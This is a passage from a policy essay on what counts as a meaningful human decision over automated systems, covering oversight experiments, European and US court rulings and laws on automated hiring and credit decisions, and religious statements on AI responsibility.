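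The death of Elaine Herzberg illustrates both the metaphor and the problem of giving an overseer too little time for a real review. In 2018 a self-driving test car in the United States hit and killed her as she crossed a road. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers a little over three metres in that time, and a driver usually needs at least a second to react.

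The operator had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber, which was testing the car, relied on her to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happened, and research on automation had long suggested that people do this badly. Prosecutors in Arizona decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

A recruiter is unlikely to face prosecution, but her position is similar if the employer's records list only her name beside each rejection. The software firm can point to the warning it displayed, and the employer can point to her training certificate.

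### What reviewers need

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these experiments tested people in poor conditions. In the JRC's experiment, the professionals and the generic AI had the same six facts about each applicant (gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score), so the professionals could add only a different opinion about how to weigh them. When interviewed, they argued that people are better at judging an individual's circumstances and qualities that are hard to measure, but the experiment gave them no chance to do this.

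A real recruiter can phone a former employer or ask the applicant about a gap in her CV, and learn something the software didn't have. The 2026 meta-analysis gives this some support. Combinations of human and AI did better, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two, when each handled different parts of a task. The analysis cautions that such patterns don't establish causes. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, also concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

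Feedback may help as well. After the first three coding tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent, although their confidence hardly changed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

Feedback is also harder to provide in recruitment than in programming. The recruiter can see how the people she hires perform, but nobody finds out whether the applicant ranked 200th would have been good at the job. To find out, an employer would have to interview a few low-ranked applicants at random, which costs money and which few managers would consider a form of oversight.

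It is also uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experimental work on oversight for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Overseers at work might catch more errors than volunteers in experiments, or fewer. A recruiter knows her trade and her firm, and may have to work with the person she picks, so she has reasons to take care that a volunteer doesn't. But she also reviews applications for months, with other work waiting and no researcher watching.

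Other replies concern what the experiments measure. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, accept that human oversight does not solve every problem, but note that it can also promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside the absence of bias. Error rates do not measure dignity, legitimacy, accountability or empathy, so they cannot refute the view that applicants are owed a human judgement.

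The JRC's results show that this can have a downside. Its professionals constantly overrode the software and applied their own judgements, including a preference for applicants from their own country. An Italian applicant whom a German recruiter rejected partly for that reason had received a human decision, but the fair AI, which ignored nationality, might have chosen her.

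## Courts and legislators on what counts as a human decision, 2021–2026

Judges and legislators have had to decide how far people can defer to a machine, as they did in the experiments, before a decision no longer counts as human. The question has usually come up because a company insisted that its staff had made a decision and the person affected did not believe it.

### Uber's team in Kraków

The best-known dispute of this kind went through the Amsterdam courts, because Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola both had Dutch companies. Uber closed the accounts of several drivers, mainly in the United Kingdom, after its software flagged possible fraud. The drivers asked how Uber had reached that decision. Uber replied that software alone had not decided anything, because employees in its Risk team in Kraków had investigated every flagged case by hand.

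In March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account. But in April, on a separate claim, it ordered Uber to reinstate drivers and held that their dismissals could count as decisions based solely on automated processing, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber did not appear in the second case, so nobody tested its description of the team. The court had also ruled against Ola in March. Anton Ekker, who represented the drivers, told the blog that as far as he knew no court had applied Article 22 of the GDPR to workers before.

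On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found too little evidence that the work in Kraków gave humans a real part in the decision. Uber had not shown that the investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the judgment. The court also had no examples or figures showing what had happened to other drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. Such figures could have shown that the team sometimes cleared drivers, if it did.

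The missing evidence counted against the company. Under the Amsterdam approach, an employer that relies on a recruiter's review must be able to show what the recruiter did, which helps rejected applicants who can't see the employer's files.

The drivers gained less than the publicity suggested. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four claimants and had not argued that its trade secrets justified a complete refusal, while the fourth claimant had not sufficiently shown that the refusal was wrong. An explanation helps a driver contest an account closure, but it does not reopen the account. The research agency Eurofound records in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) that a court found a further failure by Uber in October 2023.

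On the same day, the Court of Appeal decided related claims about how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set prices, and about Ola's "fraud probability score", earning profiles and ride allocation (WageIndicator summarises these claims separately). The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions under Article 22. The difficult question in these claims was whether the processes affected drivers seriously enough for the article to apply. The rules for distributing fares determine what a driver earns in a month, even though any single fare matters little.

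### When a score is the decision

In the Uber case, one company ran the software and employed the reviewers, but these roles are often split between organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score that predicts whether a person will meet their payment commitments and passes it to banks. After a bank refused a loan on the basis of such a score, the customer asked SCHUFA to explain its method and erase data. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions. The Hesse data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, and the customer went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

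The Wiesbaden court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the CJEU held that it is one if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. According to the evidence from Wiesbaden, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court's reason, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection. The bank admits to making the decision but can't explain the score, and the credit agency, which knows how the score works, could deny having decided anything.

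Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the scoring company's customer uses it, and the Court gave no percentage for how "strongly" the customer must rely on it. Suppose three banks buy the same score. One refuses everyone below 60, and an employee signs the letters. Another uses the score to choose which applicants must send bank statements, which a loan officer then reads. The third ignores it for existing customers. The score would probably count as a decision only at the first bank, so the scoring company's duties depend on practices it may not be able to see.

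A firm that sells a ranking tool to employers could face the same problem. If a recruiter nearly always rejects the people at the bottom of the list, the firm's ranking might be the decision, even though she signs each rejection letter. But if she overrode the ranking as often as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did, it would be hard to call it decisive, and the firm would fall outside Article 22 whether or not her overrides helped the applicants.

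The judgment did not end SCHUFA's scoring. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption permits solely automated credit scoring. The CJEU had expressed serious doubts that the exemption complied with the GDPR.

### The explanation owed to the person refused

In the next case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Recent ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that her credit score was good, so the refusal made no sense to her. Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrets, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked the CJEU how much the company had to disclose, and to whom.

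On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand the automated decision and challenge it. The headline of the press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must concern how the decision "was taken in respect of him or her". The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, not just describe credit scoring in general.

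A company explaining an automated decision does not have to hand over its algorithm. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU considered that merely communicating a complex formula would not be a sufficiently clear explanation. It suggested that a company might show how different data would have changed the result. For example, Dun & Bradstreet could tell a customer that it would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at her address for two years instead of five months. She could then point out that she has lived there for six years and that the company has confused her with someone else.

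According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a company that claims trade secrets must still give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. This is a sensible compromise, though it helps only people patient enough to pursue a complaint. CK's case, over a contract worth €120 a year, took years.

With this judgment, the Court largely answered the old question of whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. It found one in the binding right of access and did not have to rely on the preamble. But the case concerned automated decisions as defined in Article 22. An employer who can show that a recruiter played a real part in a rejection may therefore avoid the duty to explain it. The applicant would then have to rely on the weaker right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, once that right applies to recruitment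 tools.

### Britain permits more and defines more

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

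This puts the idea behind the Working Party's guidance into statute. The Act leaves "meaningful" mostly undefined but lets ministers make regulations on which cases count. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already set a test much like the Working Party's in its guidance on AI, under which reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation. A recruiter would pass by comparing a score with the rest of the file, but not by only checking that the score was copied correctly into the rejection letter.

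The Act also gives organisations less reason to pretend that a human made a decision, because they may now take most solely automated decisions without fitting them into the GDPR's three exceptions. They must inform the person, let her make representations and contest the result, and arrange for a human to intervene if she asks. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British employer can therefore openly let software reject most of the 400 applicants, while a German one would have to show that it needed to. The British applicants can still get a human to intervene, but only if they know they can ask and do so.

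### California looks at the reviewer

California's privacy regulator defined human involvement in terms an inspector could check. Its rules apply to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

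The recruiter who signs 390 rejections without reading them fails this test, however senior and well trained she is. A recruiter who reads only the top ten files also fails, at least for the candidates ranked below those ten. But a recruiter who opens every file for 20 seconds might pass, since the rules as described don't set a minimum amount of analysis.

If no human is involved, the business must tell people about the technology before using it and give them information afterwards. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision. In hiring, a business need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules do not cover smaller firms that fall below the state's thresholds for revenue and data, so applicants to those firms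 get none of these rights, even if the firms use the same software.

California has a separate law on discipline and dismissal, Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is Chapter 859 of the 2026 statutes (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a human must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. An employer that can't corroborate the output may not use it.

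An earlier, stricter version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Suppose a packer's scanner keeps losing its connection for a week and records only 62 items an hour, so a warehouse system recommends dismissing her. Her manager opens the scanner's log, finds 62 and confirms the figure. The law permits him to use this underlying data, but an independent investigation would probably have included a conversation with her.

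The law does better on transparency, because the employer must tell a dismissed worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The worker can also request a description of the data. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors. The new law covers none of these. Drivers like Uber's claimants would therefore fall outside it if they were contractors, although the earlier draft of SB 947 expressly mentioned "deactivation".

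The law does not define "primarily relies". An employer could describe the system's output as one factor among several and skip the corroboration. The first lawsuits will presumably be about this phrase. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce the law.

### Colorado looks at the output

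In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced a broad 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The new act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

Colorado's act still applies when a human takes part in the decision. The law firm ZwillGen contrasts this with California, though it thinks a company might argue that the output has no material influence if someone reviews every output alongside the inputs and judges independently. If the employer with 400 applicants has a recruiter review the ranking properly, it is exempt from California's privacy rules, but its duties in Colorado would normally remain because the ranking would still influence who gets an interview.

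Those duties include a notice before use and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. They must understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it, and must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, which in recruitment should mean the application itself. They must not "default to the system output".

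This is the most demanding definition of the group, although its last condition is as hard to check as the Working Party's test of actual influence. The act also limits the right to what is "commercially reasonable". If all 390 rejected applicants asked for a five-minute review, an employer might well call that unreasonable, even though the reviews would take less than a week's work. An applicant who disagreed could not sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

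The Colorado attorney general's draft rules of 11 August 2026 strengthen the independence of the review and the reviewer's authority to override the software, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). They leave open which of two tests decides when the law covers a tool. That choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting software, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the draft definitions are broader than those in California or the GDPR and would cover ordinary business activity.

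The act applies from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt the rules by that date. Enforcement is in some doubt. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports a suspension after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law, but Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still treats 1 January as the deadline.

| Law | Start date | What the human must do | Consequence |
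|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | 5 February 2026 | Have meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Without it, the person affected can demand information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Without it, notice, access and usually an opt-out or appeal |
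| California SB 947 (discipline and dismissal) | 1 July 2027 | Corroborate an output on which the employer primarily relies | Without it, the employer may not use the output |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | On request, review the evidence without defaulting to the output | Notice and explanation are due even if a human took part |

### Employers who judged that a human decided

New York City has the longest record of what happens when a law lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies to their tools. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions on hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

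The city's rules interpret "substantially" narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that scores applicants by software and gives an interview the same weight can therefore conclude that the law does not apply, and nobody outside the company sees that assessment.

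In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues, student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates.

The others did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have used it but decided, rightly or wrongly, that a human still made the decision. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these employers apart from those that ignored their duty. Employers also have a reason to stay silent, since an audit that reveals a disparity could help a rejected applicant sue.

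An employer in Colorado has less room for this argument because the test is whether the software's output affected the result, but the employer still makes the first assessment of whether it did. In the Amsterdam case, a court made that assessment only because some drivers sued. An applicant who was never notified about the software would find it much harder to do the same.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

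While American states were adding duties, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Regulators had read the exception for decisions necessary for a contract strictly. The proposal would make it available even if a human could have made the decision.

The argument for the change is that the exception covers almost nothing under the strict reading. A human could assess any loan application, so a bank that decides small loans by software in a few seconds can never be sure that it complies. The Commission wanted to give companies more certainty and presented the package as simplification. Another argument is that a company allowed to automate openly has less reason to put an employee in front of the software for show. Its customers would then at least have a clear right to human intervention.

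Opponents answer that the company would set its own standard. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that if necessity depends on how a firm has designed its service, automation becomes lawful "simply because the business model depends on it". An employer could build its recruitment around a ranking tool and then cite that design as the reason it needs the tool.

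Both sides have a point, but the proposal would not settle the hardest question, which is what counts as a human decision. It concerns when a company may leave a decision to software. A company that claims a human decided would still have to meet the tests set by the Court of Justice of the European Union and, in the Netherlands, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

The member states' governments seem to have dropped the change to Article 22. The Council presidency's draft of 20 February 2026 no longer contained it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed the removal. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) lists the position's main GDPR amendments without mentioning Article 22.

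The Commission's text can still return in the negotiations. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position when the Council approved its own on 21 October, and that many members of the Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, favour looser digital rules. Until the institutions agree on a final text, Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording and the CJEU's interpretation still applies.

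## Religious statements on AI and human responsibility, 2019–2026

Since 2019, churches, interfaith groups and individual clergy have issued many statements on AI. Religious leaders have mostly asked who must answer for a decision, while courts and legislators have tried to define what a person must do before a decision counts as human. Few of the religious statements say that humans must keep the important decisions for themselves, although commentators commonly sum them up as a shared demand that they do.

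### Southern Baptists and other evangelicals

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019, the same week that the EU's expert group published its ethics guidelines. The statement's 12 articles set out what the signatories affirm and deny. Strode (2019), in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, reports that nearly 70 Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders signed it, and that they meant it to help the church think about AI from a biblical perspective. Its authority rests only on the standing of its signatories.

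Article 3 approves of using AI "to inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making", according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). The signatories deny that people "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI. They reason that only humans are moral agents, and that God will judge them for their tools' actions as well as their own.

"Can" and "should" lead to different conclusions. If people *should* not cede responsibility, they have a duty, and one might infer that they must stay involved. If they *cannot* cede it, the head of personnel who lets software reject 390 applicants is responsible for every rejection, whether or not anyone read the files. This is a serious warning to her, but it gives the recruiter no instructions. At the launch, Russell Moore, then the commission's president, spoke of a temptation "to outsource moral decisions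 to algorithms", so he probably wanted people to make such decisions themselves. But Article 3 does not specify whether choosing between job applicants is a moral decision.

The article on war is firmer. Lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables "must employ human oversight or review", as quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The "or" weakens this requirement a good deal, because an officer could meet it by watching a recording of a strike the next day, after people have been killed.

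The signatories wanted people to use AI to "identify and eliminate bias inherent in human decision-making", according to Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), so they did not assume that human decisions are always better. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives them some support, since the professionals in it favoured applicants from their own country. David Brenner of the group AI and Faith told Christianity Today that the statement was strong on theology but weaker on the practical problems of new technology.

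In June 2023 messengers, the delegates whom member churches send to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting, adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. The statement that humans alone "bear the moral responsibility" for developing and using these tools is in the preamble. The operative part calls on leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment", and encourages users to be honest and not to deceive others for gain. An employer could follow these operative provisions and still leave every decision to software.

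Such resolutions are "not binding on the conscience" of any Southern Baptist, a former head of the commission explained in The Christian Post (2023), but he considers them a serious indicator of where the members agree. Alford (2023) reports in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* that the resolution will also guide the convention's lobbyists, so its main practical effect may be on legislators. Other American and British churches have been slower to take a position. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists a task force that the Episcopal Church set up in 2024 and a British Methodist working group from the same year.

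### The Rome Call

On 28 February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that advises on bioethics, launched the Call for AI Ethics, a declaration for companies and governments. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it with the Academy, according to Digital Watch's *Call for AI Ethics signed in Vatican*. Fortune (2020) noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon did not sign. Cisco joined in 2024.

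The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) contains six principles.

1. Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
2. Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings.
3. Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency".
4. Impartiality: nobody should create or act according to bias.
5. Reliability: systems must work reliably.
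6. Security and privacy: systems must work securely and respect users' privacy.

The third principle is about how designers and deployers behave. None of the six principles requires a human to take or approve any decision. The declaration's website now gives a different version under the heading "Accountability": "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does" (Rome Call's *The Call*). This is more specific because a company has to be able to name a person, but that person could be a director who has never seen an application.

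The Call's section on rights comes closer to protecting the applicant. It proposes considering a "duty of explanation", under which systems would give people information about the logic behind a decision. The EU later made a similar idea binding through the AI Act and the Court of Justice's ruling for the Austrian phone customer.

Signatories commit themselves to the principles, but nobody checks whether they comply, and a company that broke them would risk only some damage to its reputation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The Wall Street Journal (*Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, 2020) that signing affirmed the company's commitment to a clear focus on ethical issues. Fortune expected critics to find the principles vague, impractical and lacking in enforcement mechanisms, and those criticisms are fair.

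Leaders of other religions have since signed the Call. In January 2023 representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, signed it at the Vatican. Buddhist leaders and others signed in Hiroshima in July 2024, where the organisers added a text on generative AI. The Call is easy for them to accept because it cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three times and never mentions God. For the same reason, a signature is little evidence of what Islam or Buddhism would require of someone who uses AI.

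### Latter-day Saints and the World Council of Churches

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, widely known as the Mormon church, published principles in March 2024 for its own use of AI. Under the heading of accountability, it commits to regularly testing and reviewing the outputs of its systems. The principles apply only to the church's own work, but it can discipline staff who ignore them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* quotes the church's handbook for members as stating that AI "cannot replace the gift of divine inspiration" or the work a person must do to receive it. Members must therefore still make decisions about their own lives themselves. For example, a member who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs must still pray and think about it.

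The World Council of Churches (WCC), which brings together Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, cannot give its members orders. In June 2023 its central committee invited them to press their governments for regulation and "accountability frameworks" (WCC, *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*, 2023).

Jerry Pillay, general secretary of the World Council of Churches, was much more specific about weapons in his *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026), a speech to an international interfaith network. He argued that autonomous systems should never have "ultimate authority over life and death decisions", because machines lack moral reasoning and empathy, and because delegating such decisions undermines the dignity God gave every human being. In his view, meaningful human control means that people can interrupt the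 system at any stage, that soldiers "fully comprehend" what it can do, and that humans answer for the harm it causes.

The second condition is stricter than the AI Act, whose drafters replaced "fully" with "properly". The third is vague about who is accountable. The organisers had asked Pillay whether it should be the programmer, the commander, the government or the machine. He ruled out only the machine, so it is unclear which of the others would answer for the strike on the bus.

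In June 2026 the WCC went further and joined more than 100 organisations in calling for a halt to AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* reports that the call includes systems that only support human decisions. The signatories would therefore object to software that proposes targets even when a commander makes the final choice. Readers of the research on automation bias might find this position reasonable, but most governments would not.

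Rocco reports in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* that a cross-faith group in the United States wrote to the armed services committees of both houses, asking for enforceable legal standards for human control over lethal force.

### "Under human control"

On 23 October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement in Rome at a summit hosted by the American Security Foundation. The signatories included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals; Rabbi David Bashevkin; and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre. They called on companies, governments and believers to ensure that AI "remains secure, safe, ethical, and under human control", according to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

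The statement mostly concerns control of the technology as a whole, although its headline suggests a rule about decisions. Its clearest demand is that nobody develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the broader public. This applies the idea of "human in command" to a whole society. A recruitment tool that rejects applicants by itself could be entirely under control in this sense, since the employer can switch it off.

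The signatories discuss the people affected by AI systems. They complain that authoritative systems are "subordinating human judgment and agency", that biased ones harm vulnerable groups most, and that systems built for efficiency miss important nuances. They call for independent evaluation and for safeguards to protect children and other vulnerable people. The complaint about nuance could apply to a rejected applicant, but independent evaluation would not lead anyone to read her file.

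### Trust, agency, intention and duty

The scriptures of Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism contain ideas of responsibility that bear on software, but applying them requires interpretation, and believers will disagree.

The central idea in Islam is trusteeship. In the Qur'an (33:72), God offers a trust, *amāna*, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it, and the human being accepts it. Another verse (4:58) commands people to return what others have entrusted to them and to judge justly between people. A well-known saying of the Prophet Muhammad compares each person to a shepherd who must answer for the flock. A trustee can use help, so an employer may presumably use software if she checks that it is fit for the job and answers for the result. The case for a human decision is stronger where someone acts as a judge, because classical Islamic jurists required judges to have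 personal qualities, including sanity and adulthood, that a machine can't have.

Jewish law has a close parallel to an automated system. An agent's act normally counts as the act of the person who sent him, but nobody can appoint an agent to commit a wrong, so an agent who commits one is liable himself. The Talmud (Bava Metzia 10b) considers a thief whose courtyard acquires a stolen animal for him when the animal wanders in. If the courtyard is his agent, the thief might escape liability. One of the rabbis' answers is that the exception for wrongdoing applies only to an agent who can choose whether to act, and a courtyard can't, so the thief is liable. By analogy, an employer could not shift the blame for an unfair rejection to its ranking tool, because the tool cannot refuse an instruction either.

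This is a rule about liability and would not require a person to read the files. Rabbinic teaching on courts comes closer to requiring that. The Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, prescribes three judges for disputes over money (Sanhedrin 1:1) and warns against judging alone, since only God does that (Avot 4:8). The AI Act's two-person check on face recognition rests on a similar distrust of decisions made by one person. Hiring is not a trial, however, so the rabbinic rules apply to it only by analogy.

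Buddhist ethics judges actions mainly by intention. In the Aṅguttara Nikāya (6.63), the Buddha defines karma, action with moral consequences, as intention. If software has no intentions, moral responsibility falls on the people who use it and depends on their reasons for using it. The monastic code accordingly holds a monk responsible for a killing he orders, but it is much more lenient about unintended harm. By this standard, a recruiter who honestly overlooks a CV that screening software misread has done little wrong. An employer who buys the software so that nobody has to face the applicants may have done worse, even if its rankings are accurate. An inspector could hardly test for that motive, and a rule about who signs the letters to applicants would not address it.

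The relevant Hindu concept is *dharma*, or duty. In the Bhagavad Gita (3.35), the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that it is better to do one's own duty imperfectly than another's well. A recruiter might take this as a reason to judge applicants herself even if software is more accurate, a choice she could not justify by outcomes. But the verse concerns duties that come with a person's place in society, and her employer could reply that her duty is to find the best candidate by whatever means. Near the end (18.63), Krishna, though a god, leaves the decision to Arjuna, asking him to reflect on what he has heard and then do as he chooses.

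None of the four religions has a body that speaks for all its followers. Sunni Muslims can consult many muftis and councils, while most Shia Muslims follow a senior jurist of their choice. Israel's Chief Rabbinate has legal powers over Jewish marriage there but no authority over most Jews elsewhere. National councils govern monks in some Buddhist countries, and Hindu teachers lead their own orders and movements. The rabbis, sheikhs and monks who signed the Rome Call may be influential, but they committed mainly themselves and their organisations.

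### Who has to decide, and about whom

The table compares the six Christian and joint statements whose demands are most explicit.

| Statement | Addressed to | What people must do | What it offers those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical principles, 2019 | Churches | Keep moral responsibility, and oversee or review lethal action | Equal dignity, no coercive use of their data |
| Rome Call, 2020 | Companies, governments, international bodies | Design and deploy AI responsibly | Freedom from discrimination, perhaps an explanation |
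| Southern Baptist resolution, 2023 | Civic, industry and government leaders, users | Use AI with care and honesty | Respect for dignity, no deceit |
| Latter-day Saints' principles, 2024 | The church itself | Test and review outputs | Privacy |
| Christian and Jewish statement, 2025 | Companies, governments, believers | Keep AI under human control | Safeguards for vulnerable people |
| WCC general secretary's speech, 2026 | Religious leaders | Understand AI weapons, be able to interrupt them, and answer for them | Protection of life and dignity |

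None of the six statements would require the employer to have anyone read the 390 files. The statements that come closest to requiring a human decision concern killing, and even there the evangelicals accept review as an alternative to oversight. UNESCO's member states went further in a secular text, calling for humans to make the final determination wherever a decision is irreversible.

The gap probably arises because most of these statements focus on the person who acts and must account for it, to God or to others. Accountability alone does not require a human decision. The churches' belief that every person bears the image of God could support the claim that applicants are owed a human decision, but neither the evangelical signatories nor the Southern Baptist messengers drew that conclusion. The Vatican did more to connect the belief to the claim in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) and *Magnifica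 Humanitas* (2026).

### The Faith-AI Covenant

The most recent attempt at a common text directly involves AI companies. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities runs it with Precognition, the London advisory firm of Joanna Shields, a former British minister and technology executive. The first meeting took place behind closed doors in New York on 30 April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic attended, as did Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Baha'i participants (Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, 2026). Google and Amazon Web Services joined the Paris meeting in June, which the Holy See and the WCC also attended (Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, *Faith-AI Covenant Paris Roundtable Explores Human Dignity, Trust and Resilience*, 2026).

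A third meeting followed in Nairobi on 13 October, and the organisers scheduled a fourth for Singapore on 4 December, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported the day before. The organisers have not yet published a covenant. In October they were still seeking to develop "principles and voluntary commitments", with a launch in Abu Dhabi in 2027, according to *Faith-AI Covenant Nairobi Roundtable addresses human dignity, youth resilience, African voices* (2026), a report by WAM, the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates. The first announcement had scheduled the whole series for 2026.

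It is also unclear whether the covenant will address decisions about people. Participants in Paris discussed deepfakes and people who turn to chatbots for guidance. Those in Nairobi mainly discussed radicalisation and children's emotional development, though human oversight in African contexts also came up. These are reasonable concerns for clergy, who meet the people affected. But a covenant about chatbots' advice to lonely teenagers might not cover the employer's ranking tool.

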